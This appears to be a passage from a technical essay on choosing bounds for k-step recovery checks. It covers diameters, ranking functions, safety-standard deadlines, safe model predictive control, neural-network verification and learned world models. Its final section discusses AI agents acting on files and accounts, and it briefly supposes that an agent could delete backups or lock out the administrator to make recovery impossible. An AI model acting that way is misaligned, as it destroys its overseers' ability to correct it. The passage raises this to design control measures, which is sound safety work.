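The diameters are poor choices for k because they cover the robot's whole working life, while the return home depends only on its distance from home. They can't be reduced when used as bounds for n. Any variable that rises by one at every step makes the diameter at least as large as the variable's range, so a model with a slow drift variable needs a deep check or a proof by induction.

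Computing these numbers can be harder than the check itself. For a model with all its states listed, finding the diameter takes polynomial time, while finding the recurrence diameter is NP-hard. For compact descriptions, Abdulaziz and Berger report that finding the diameter is Π₂ᵖ-hard and finding the recurrence diameter is NEXP-hard. NEXP allows exponential time even for checking a proposed answer. They found that computing the recurrence diameter of a whole planning problem was mostly impractical. Computing it for small pieces of the problem worked much better, and they combined the results into an upper bound for the whole. These bounds were often orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones, and a planner that used them solved more problems.

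The recurrence diameters of simplified versions of a system, each with only some of its variables, can be combined into a bound on the diameter of the whole system. Their ordinary diameters can't be combined this way, so Abdulaziz and Berger worked with recurrence diameters, even though they are harder to compute.

### Diameters that do not depend on the number of processes

Quantified SMT has produced very small diameters for one class of systems. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2020) describes algorithms that let a group of processes agree even if some crash or send false messages. All the processes move in rounds, and each decides what to do by counting messages. The aim is to verify such an algorithm for every number of processes at once.

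One example is FloodMin. Each process starts with the value 0 or 1, sends its value to all the others in every round, and then keeps the smallest value it has received. Suppose only one process has a 0, and it crashes while sending, so only one other process receives the 0. That process crashes in the same way in the next round, and so on. With f crashes, it takes f + 1 rounds for all the surviving processes to get the 0. But the system can reach the same configuration in two rounds. In the first, the original process crashes while sending, and f − 1 others receive the 0. In the second, those f − 1 processes crash while sending the 0 to all the survivors.

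The procedure for finding a diameter tries d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each d, an SMT solver checks whether every path of d + 1 rounds has a corresponding path of at most d rounds with the same start and end. The numbers of processes and faults are variables in the formula, so a single answer covers all their permitted values. The first d for which the solver confirms the condition is the diameter. Konnov and colleagues found diameters from 1 to 8 for algorithms in the literature, and the solvers handled the quantified formulas surprisingly well. If a bounded check up to the diameter finds no bad configuration, it proves that the system never reaches one, however many processes there are.

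This procedure may run forever, because some systems of this kind have no finite diameter and the general problem is undecidable. Its result also depends on what the state contains. The two-round path can replace the 101-round one only because the model does not count rounds; a round counter would make their end states differ, as wear does for the robot. A shortcut keeps only the start and end states of the path it replaces, so if a recovery must avoid certain states on the way, the engineer has to remove those states from the recovery rule before computing its diameter.

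The robot's result, by comparison, holds for one size of model. The check covers distances up to 5, so it doesn't apply to a robot with a range of 50. Software checks often have a size limit too. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (Reinhard, 2024) gives the example of a sorting program, which a bounded model checker might test on lists of up to S elements for D steps each. Reinhard characterised completeness thresholds for the size limit for some simple programs that go through an array without allocating or freeing memory. For these programs, a proof of memory safety for certain small sizes extends to all sizes. Without such a result, the size limit belongs in the report with n and k.

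### Deriving k from a quantity that falls

A ranking function measures how far a state is from recovery. In the previous section it was a whole number that fell by at least 1 with each chosen step. More generally, suppose that a ranking function V is at most V_max in every reachable state and greater than 0 in every reachable state outside G. Suppose also that from every reachable state outside G, some step either enters G or lowers V by at least c, where c is greater than 0. The system can then return within

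k = V_max / c, rounded up

steps, because if it were still outside G after that many, V would have fallen to 0 or below. For the repaired robot, V is the distance to the dock, so V_max = 5 and c = 1 give k = 5 again. If the range were 50, the same argument would give k = 50 without another search.

For the original robot, the argument fails at wear 1000, where no step lowers the distance. A ranking function therefore justifies k only if an invariant excludes such states.

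The minimum decrease c is essential. If a robot covers half of the remaining distance in every step, its distance always falls, but it never gets to exactly 0. Control engineers have a similar tool for such systems, the Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should settle. Often, each step multiplies it by a factor λ below 1 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The safe set then needs some width. If G contains every state with V ≤ ε, and V starts above ε, the number of steps is

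k = ln(V_max / ε) / ln(1 / λ), rounded up

Suppose a robot starts 5 metres from its dock, closes 20% of the remaining distance in each step and counts as docked within 0.1 metres. Each step multiplies the distance by λ = 0.8, so the robot needs ln(50) / ln(1.25) ≈ 17.5 steps, which rounds up to k = 18. Making the safe set ten times narrower would add about 10 steps.

The guaranteed decrease must account for the worst disturbance during the return. If the robot drives 1 metre towards the dock in each step but wind can push it back by up to 0.3 metres, the guaranteed decrease c is 0.7 metres, and a return from 5 metres may take 8 steps instead of 5. An average decrease measured in trials can't justify k in this way because it isn't guaranteed at every step.

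A limit on harm bounds k in the same way. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021) looks for the lowest-cost plan that reaches a goal. If one plan is known and every action costs at least c_min, no better plan can have more steps than the known plan's cost divided by c_min. Similarly, in a recovery check with a harm limit H, if every move does at least c_min harm, every acceptable return has at most H / c_min steps. The robot that had to choose between a busy road and a quiet path had a harm limit of 6, and its least harmful move did 1 unit of harm. The quiet path takes exactly six moves, and a check with k = 6 and the harm limit in its target misses no acceptable return.

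This bound doesn't exist if some steps do no harm, since a return could then contain any number of them. The diameter can't replace it. In one of Abdulaziz's examples, a direct step costs 3, while a detour through a third state costs 1 + 1. The diameter is 1, so a check with k = 1 and a cost limit of 2 would fail even though the detour is acceptable. The recurrence diameter is still a valid bound, because cutting a loop out of a path never raises its cost. Abdulaziz recommends a smaller one, the sublist diameter. This is the length of the longest sequence that can remain after deleting as many actions as possible from a sequence without changing where it ends. It is never larger than the recurrence diameter, and practical methods can estimate it from parts of a system.

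### Deadlines from safety standards

A deadline has to come from outside the model, unlike the grounds for choosing k given so far. It is usually based on how long people or equipment can tolerate a fault before it causes harm. Two safety standards define such times.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 uses the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the 2018 definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. According to *FTTI* (2024), this is the time if the safety mechanisms do not act. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that defines its vocabulary, is marked for revision, so a justification of k should name the edition it uses.

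For chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, IEC 61511 uses the process safety time, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) quotes as the time between a failure in the process or its basic control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The standard notes that this time is a property of the process alone. The safety function must detect the failure and finish its action early enough, allowing for delays in the process, such as the time a vessel takes to cool. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* adds that the response must be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

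Neither time can be used directly as k, because part of it passes before recovery begins. Texas Instruments treats the longest time a safety mechanism takes to detect a fault as a separate interval, and the system moves to its safe state only after detection. To get k, the engineer has to subtract the detection time and any lag in the machinery, then divide the remainder by the length of one step.

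*FTTI* uses the example of a car that must not accelerate unintentionally, with an interval of 500 milliseconds. Suppose that one step of the model is 50 milliseconds, detection takes up to 100 and the brakes need 60 to take effect:

| | Milliseconds | Whole steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerant time interval | 500 | 10 |
| After subtracting detection | 400 | 8 |
| After subtracting the brakes' lag | 340 | 6 |
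| After allowing for detection partway through a step | 290 | 5 |

After subtracting detection and lag, only 5 steps are left for the recovery, so k = 5. The number of steps must be rounded down, since rounding up would allow more time than there is. If the model already includes detection and lag as steps in which the system can't yet respond, the deadline starts at the fault and k = 10, because subtracting them would count them twice.

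Different hazards have different intervals, so a system may need several properties of the form AG(BAD → EF≤k G), each with its own trigger and k. Passing the EF check is necessary but not enough, because a safety standard requires the safety function to act in time. The engineer also has to check AF≤k or put the real safety function into the recovery rule.

The interval can be the weakest part of the argument. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 tells engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* adds that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. If one engineer thinks the car becomes dangerous after 500 milliseconds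 and another says 400, k falls from 5 to 3. It therefore makes sense to run the check for both values of k and report whether the result changes.

### Sweeping k

Running the check for a range of k lets the engineer report more than a single pass or failure: for each value, the share of reachable states from which the system can return to safety within k steps. The table below gives these shares for the robot model, which is small enough to count exactly. The last column is for the supply chain and shows how many of the ten smallest states after a disturbance lie in each region, based on the sets that Özkan and Würdemann published.

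| k | Robot, to depth 900 | Robot, to depth 1,000 | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1 of 10 |
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.6% | 8 of 10 |
| 4 | 83.4% | 83.2% | 8 of 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 99.75% | 8 of 10 |
| 6 | 100% | 99.75% | 10 of 10 |

This table shows the owner who wanted the robot home in three moves that it would miss the deadline from a third of the states, and that two more moves would be enough for nearly all of those. This is useful for negotiating a requirement but a poor way to set one after the fact, because the smallest k that reaches 100% reflects what the system can do, not how long people can wait.

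In the supply chain, the last two states to recover are those where one store holds three products and the rest of the chain is empty. To restock, the chain has to make two products, move both to the warehouse and ship one to the empty store, which takes five steps. The sixth step is probably a purchase from the full store during the restocking. The share of states that can recover within k steps may therefore still rise after staying the same for several values of k.

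The shares are fractions of states, and they can be very different from probabilities. Only 0.25% of the robot's reachable states are stranded, but a robot that drives out to distance 5 and stays there will certainly end up in one. An engineer with records of real operation can also weight the states by how often they occur, which gives a more practical figure. This figure should appear beside the unweighted share, because a rare state may be the one that matters.

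Exact counting is often infeasible in large models, so the engineer has to sample. Sampling works well for finding slow recoveries, which are common, but badly for finding lost states, which are rare. If 100 states are drawn at random from the 5,991 that the robot can reach, the chance of missing all 15 lost states is about 78%. With 1,000 draws, it is still about 8%. Sampling can help to choose k, but showing that no state is lost requires a solver or a proof.

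### A model justification for the robot

The following justification covers the repaired robot.

The robot may stay away from the dock or move out only if its wear w and its distance d from the dock satisfy w + d ≤ 1000 after the step. It may always move back while w is below 1000. We checked that the robot can get to the dock in at most k moves from every state it can reach under this rule, where one step is one move and adds one unit of wear. We chose k = 5 on technical grounds, as the owner has set no deadline. The recovery regions stop growing at R_5, so a larger k would not make any failing state pass, and a smaller k is not enough because the robot needs five moves from (5, 5). We checked every depth from 0 to n = 1,000. Wear rises by one with each step until it reaches 1000, and the robot then stays at the dock, so no new state can appear after depth 1,000. A smaller n would miss the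 state (0, 1000), which first appears at that depth. The check passed at every depth. All 5,976 reachable states are in R_5, so AG EF G holds for the model, and a separate induction proof gives the same result. The choice of k no longer holds if the robot can go further than distance 5, if its route home can become longer, or if the owner sets a deadline of fewer than five moves. The choice of n no longer holds if the wear limit rises or if the model gains another slowly changing quantity, such as battery capacity. The result itself no longer holds if a move back can add more than one unit of wear, or if anyone can carry a worn robot away from the dock. Any of these changes requires a new check.

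## Systems with learned parts: what has been checked and at what size

The robot in the running example follows rules that an engineer wrote down. Many systems instead have a learned controller, usually a neural network trained to choose actions, or a learned world model, which is trained on data to predict the next state. Either can go into the transition rule, but a learned controller makes the formula much larger, and a learned world model introduces prediction errors that can grow with every step.

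### Safe model predictive control

The closest working relative of a k-step recovery check runs while the system operates. A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new state. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, add a condition: the controller may take an action only if that action begins a plan that reaches a safe region T steps later and breaks no safety limit on the way. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, does the following at each time step:

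1. Look for a plan of T steps that ends in the safe region.
2. If there is one, store it and carry out its first action.
3. If there is none, carry out the next action of the stored plan.
4. If the stored plan has run out, follow a backup policy, a simple controller that comes with the safe region.

For the robot, the safe region would be the dock and the backup policy would be "stay". With T = 6, the robot can go as far as distance 5, because the plan has room for the last move out and five moves back. With T = 4, it can go only as far as distance 3. At (4, 995) it may stay or turn back, but it may not move out, because it could not return to the dock from (5, 996). The controller therefore satisfies the repair rule w + d ≤ 1000, even though nobody worked out that rule in advance.

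SafeMPC also rejects actions after which the system would take too long to return to safety. A check before deployment would raise a false alarm about such a slow recovery. In SafeMPC, rejecting these actions reduces performance but not safety.

The safe region needs a policy because the system keeps running after a plan's T steps end. If the robot returns to the busy dock, which it must leave at once, and the solver finds no new plan, the robot has no safe next move even though it returned as planned. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) required the backup policy to keep the system inside the safe region forever. The 2019 version lets the system leave the region, provided that the policy keeps it within the safety limits forever. For example, a car's backup policy might start from the centre of the lane and let the car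 drift a little, as long as it stays in the lane.

The safety proof is an induction over time steps. At the start, the system is in the safe region. If the solver finds no plan, the backup policy keeps the system safe. If it finds one, the plan stays within the limits and ends in the safe region, where the backup policy can take over. Suppose that the controller has a safe plan at some later time and carries out its first action. If the solver then finds a new plan, that plan is safe for the same reason. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe region. So the controller always has a safe action, even if the solver never succeeds again.

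### How the proof handles a learned model

SafeMPC's world model combines known physics with a correction learned by a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm turns these margins into a sequence of ellipsoids, one per step, each large enough to contain the true state with high probability. The last ellipsoid must fit entirely inside the safe region.

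There must exist a single plan that makes the system end up safe for all model errors within the margins. Adding possible transitions to the model can therefore only make such a plan harder to find, unlike with EF.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a limit. Many other methods bound the risk separately for each step, which is much weaker over a long run. With an independent 1% risk per step, a system would almost certainly fail within 1,000 steps.

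In Koller and colleagues' first experiment, a controller learned the dynamics of a simulated upright pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back upright once it tips past a certain angle. They tried T from 1 to 5. With T = 1, the controller could test only states one step from the safe region, and it soon stopped learning much. T = 4 worked best. With T = 5, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the controller became too cautious.

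In the second experiment, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop before the end. Besides the return plan, the controller made a longer plan for the task, and both plans began with the same action. The baseline made only the task plan, with approximate safety limits. Each setting had eight episodes of 50 steps, repeated six times.

| Steps in the task plan | Failures, no return plan | Failures, return plan with T = 2 | Cost, no return plan | Cost, return plan with T = 2 |
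|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are for the last episode of successful runs only. With a task plan of 15 steps, the return plan prevented every failure with almost no loss of performance. With shorter task plans, the cart stayed safe but performed much worse.

The experiments don't fully meet the conditions of the proof. The proof requires uncertainty margins of a certain width, but Koller and colleagues used a fixed width because the theoretical one can be too conservative. They also computed the backup policies from the true dynamics, which a designer of a real system wouldn't know exactly. Even with no failures in 48 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

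### Safety filters

The same idea can protect a system from any learned controller, including one designed without regard to safety. A safety filter takes the action the controller proposes and finds the closest action that begins a valid plan back to a safe set. In *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) build such a filter for linear systems with bounded disturbances and uncertain parameters. Like SafeMPC, it keeps the last valid plan as a fallback. They tested it on simulated systems with up to 16 state variables.

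Their filter becomes less restrictive as it runs. Each measurement can rule out some parameter values, and a plan that has to work for fewer values is easier to find. The filter can also expand its safe set to include states from which it has already found a plan, together with the states between them. Later plans only have to reach this larger set, so the system can go further from the original set without a longer planning horizon. The larger set works like the intermediate sets in a staged recovery.

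A filter can also get a system stuck. In an example from Koller and colleagues, a system at 0 can move along the whole numbers, and negative numbers are unsafe. The state with the highest reward is −1, and the next best is 1. The learned controller keeps proposing a move to −1, and the filter keeps replacing it with the closest safe action, which is to stay at 0. The system never reaches 1, although it could safely do so in one step. SafeMPC avoids this by planning the task and the return to safety together.

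### Checking at run time or beforehand

A run-time check starts from one measured state, so it doesn't need an exploration depth or a list of reachable states. It also makes slow drift easier to catch. The bounded check had to unroll 996 steps to find the robot's first stranded state, while a run-time check would reject the move into that state with a six-step plan.

But an engineer learns little from a run-time check before the system starts, and the controller may turn out to reject so many actions that the system is useless. The check also relies on correct measurements and on a solver that finishes in time, although the stored plan covers an occasional late result. If something outside the model interferes, such as a person carrying a worn robot away from its dock, the system may already be in a state with no way back. A check of all reachable states can find such states while the engineer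 can still change the design, provided that the run rule includes the interference. Neither kind of check can detect drift in a variable that the model omits.

### Turning a neural network into constraints

To check a neural-network controller beforehand, the engineer has to write the network as part of the formula. In a common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, x). After training, the weights are fixed numbers, so x is a linear function of the inputs. The output adds a choice between two cases:

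(x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (x > 0 ∧ y = x)

With N neurons there are up to 2^N combinations of cases, although many of them may be impossible.

Each unrolled step needs its own copy of the network. The weights are the same at every step, but the input changes, so a neuron that outputs 0 at one step may be active at the next. A cruise controller with 100 neurons therefore adds 5,000 two-way choices over 50 steps, and a controller with 500 neurons adds 25,000.

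In a recovery query, a learned controller in the run rule must be copied into each of the n steps of the outward path. If it also steers the return, the query needs k more copies, but the "for all" over recovery inputs disappears as long as nothing else can interfere. A learned world model must be copied into every step of both the outward path and the return, for n + k copies, and the "for all" remains.

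Published bounded checks of learned controllers mostly test whether something bad can happen on any run. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a tool that makes k copies of the network for bounded model checking and k + 1 copies for the inductive step of k-induction. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) reported that a bounded check of a pendulum controller found a violation at step 51 after about 30 minutes. Its method could be much faster than ReluPlex, a solver designed for neural networks.

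### Sizes and times in 2026

Most current tools compute a set of states for each step rather than giving the unrolled formula to a general solver. Each set contains every state the system could be in at that step, and usually some that it couldn't. If these sets meet the requirement, the system does too. If not, the result is inconclusive unless the tool finds an actual run that breaks the requirement.

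Tools of this kind meet every year in the ARCH competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four of them did on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers:

| Task | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 50 | verified by four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Drive a simple vehicle to a target | 4 | 50 | verified by three tools in 7 to 11 s |
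| Drive around an obstacle, robust controller | 4 | 30 | verified by four tools in 2 to 33 s |
| Drive around an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 30 | verified by two tools in 135 and 412 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height and keep it there | 12 | 50 | verified by two tools in 33 and 3,466 s |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | verified by one tool in 227 s, for fewer starting states |
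| Dock a spacecraft without going too fast | 4 | 40 | not verified by any tool |

The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a system is to verify. Two tools verified the 12-variable quadrotor, but the four-variable docking task remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking task's difficulty to its nonlinear speed limit. For the cart, they suspect that the frequent interaction between controller and cart makes the computed sets too large. One tool verified the cart after each variable's starting range was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

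The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In the obstacle task, one tool took 2.3 seconds to verify the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and 412 seconds to verify the standard controller.

All of these networks have fewer than a thousand neurons. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool intended for larger networks. It builds one graph containing a copy of the controller and the dynamics for each step, then computes bounds for the whole graph on graphics processors. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by dividing the range of a state variable or by fixing whether a neuron is active.

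CLIPPER produced results for 10 of 12 instances in discrete-time versions of the ARCH tasks, compared with eight for the next best tool, but failed on the quadrotor and the docking task. It was between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast as two earlier tools that encode everything as constraints with integer variables. On the simple vehicle, for example, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and the older tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. But CORA, which propagates sets of states, took 13 seconds.

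Some of these tasks are close to a k-step recovery check. For example, the simple vehicle has to reach its target within 50 steps from every state in a given box, whatever small disturbances occur. If G is the target, this property is AF≤50 G for those starting states.

The box measures only 0.05 by 0.05 in position, while the vehicle starts about 10 units from its target. Covering a 10-by-10 area would take 40,000 such boxes. At 7 seconds each, that is more than three days of computation for a single narrow range of headings and speeds. Larger boxes or parallel hardware would help, but checking recovery from all reachable states is a much larger computation than these benchmarks. The controller in the benchmarks is also fixed, so they don't include the search for a recovery.

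### How far ahead a learned model can see

A return plan is only as good as the model that predicts it. In some systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error is multiplied by e^λ at each step, with λ above 0, the prediction stays within a given tolerance for about

T = ln(tolerance / starting error) / λ

steps. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, derives this accuracy horizon for learned world models and shows that in the worst case it cannot be longer.

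If λ is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.1 metres and the starting error is 0.001 metres, the horizon is ln(100) / 0.1, or about 46 steps. Making the starting error ten times smaller adds only 23 steps. A return of 100 steps would need a starting error of less than 0.000005 metres, so collecting more training data is an inefficient way to justify a larger k.

A learned model also makes a new error at every step. How these errors add up depends on whether the system amplifies, preserves or dampens them. With a new error of 0.001 at each step and the same tolerance:

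| Effect on earlier errors | λ | Steps within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| amplified | 0.1 | 24 |
| preserved | 0 | 100 |
| dampened | −0.1 | no limit, as the total stays below 0.011 |

If k is larger than the accuracy horizon, the check may pass based on predictions too inaccurate to show that the system can really return to safety. The limit is less strict when the system can correct its course along the way. SafeMPC's plans include feedback that steers the system back towards the predicted path, which keeps the ellipsoids smaller. The relevant λ is then the growth rate with feedback.

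Errors in the robot's predicted wear persist from step to step. Suppose a learned model predicts one unit of wear per step and the true figure is 1.01. According to the model, a robot at distance 5 can still get home at step 995. In reality, it is stranded from step 987. A run-time check that measures wear before each move would be off by only about 0.06 units over a six-step plan, so a reserve of one unit would be enough.

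The growth rate is itself an estimate. Wang trained models of several chaotic systems, and for the three-variable Lorenz system the learned model's growth rate was within 8% of the true one. For a 40-variable system, a standard network's rate was about 3.4 times the true one, while a network with the system's symmetry built in recovered the rate well. Overestimating the rate makes k smaller than necessary, but underestimating it is more dangerous because an estimate of half the true rate doubles the apparent horizon.

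The formula no longer predicts the horizon when λ is close to 0. Wang found this in a simulated object-pushing task, where the measured growth rate had almost no relation to how long predictions stayed accurate.

### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that the world model it needs can exist for systems that act in the open world. Real environments contain more relevant variables than anyone can list, and people may respond to an AI system in ways that no transition rule captures. Defenders reply that the model only has to cover a bounded domain, such as one warehouse, and can include explicit uncertainty about whatever it can't predict exactly.

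SafeMPC and the safety filter show that this reply can work for small physical systems, but both rely on assumptions about what is unknown. Koller and colleagues point out that nobody can give reliable uncertainty margins for an arbitrary unknown function, so they assume that the error in their physics model is smooth, with a known bound on its complexity. Didier and colleagues assume that the true parameters lie in a known range. An engineer can use physics to defend such assumptions for a pendulum, but it is hard to see what would justify a similar bound on how customers, employees or attackers behave.

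If the critics are right, a pass is weak evidence about the real system, whatever the value of k. A smaller k reduces accumulated prediction error but doesn't make up for a variable missing from the model. Failures would still be useful, because the engineer could try to reproduce the failing run on the real system.

If the defenders are right, a conditional k-step guarantee is possible, such as "While the robot is in this warehouse, it can return to its dock within k steps with probability at least 99%." The engineer would have to keep k within the accuracy horizon. The system would need a separate trigger for when the robot leaves the warehouse, and a response that doesn't rely on the model, such as cutting power to the motors. It could also check each prediction against what happens and stop relying on the model when an observation falls outside the margins.

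Both positions can be right, each about different systems. The evidence so far favours the defenders for machines with well-understood physics and a few variables, but gives them little support for systems whose environment is mainly people and other software.

### AI agents that act on files and accounts

AI agents that edit files, send messages or make purchases can cause damage that is hard to undo, but there is little formal work on whether their actions are recoverable. There seems to be no published k-step recovery check of such an agent.

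For example, suppose an agent manages a folder of files with backups from the last 30 days. The safe set G contains the states in which every file matches the version its owner last approved. The recovery rule lets an administrator restore one file per step. If the agent can change 12 files before anyone looks, k has to be at least 12.

If nobody notices a bad change for 30 days, the last good backup disappears and the change becomes permanent. The system would still pass a check that covers only the first 30 days. If G also requires that no unapproved message has gone out, a single unapproved email immediately and permanently puts the system outside G, because no later step can unsend it.

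The hardest part is the transition rule. One command can start a program that changes other files, alerts other people or triggers a payment, and the critics' objection would apply in full to a model of all these effects. A run-time check could avoid some of this modelling by allowing only commands with a tested way to undo them and holding all others for human approval. The engineer would then need a reliable list of reversible commands instead of a model of everything an agent might do. The list would still have to state how long each undo remains possible and who can carry it out, since an agent could make recovery impossible by deleting the backups or locking out the administrator.
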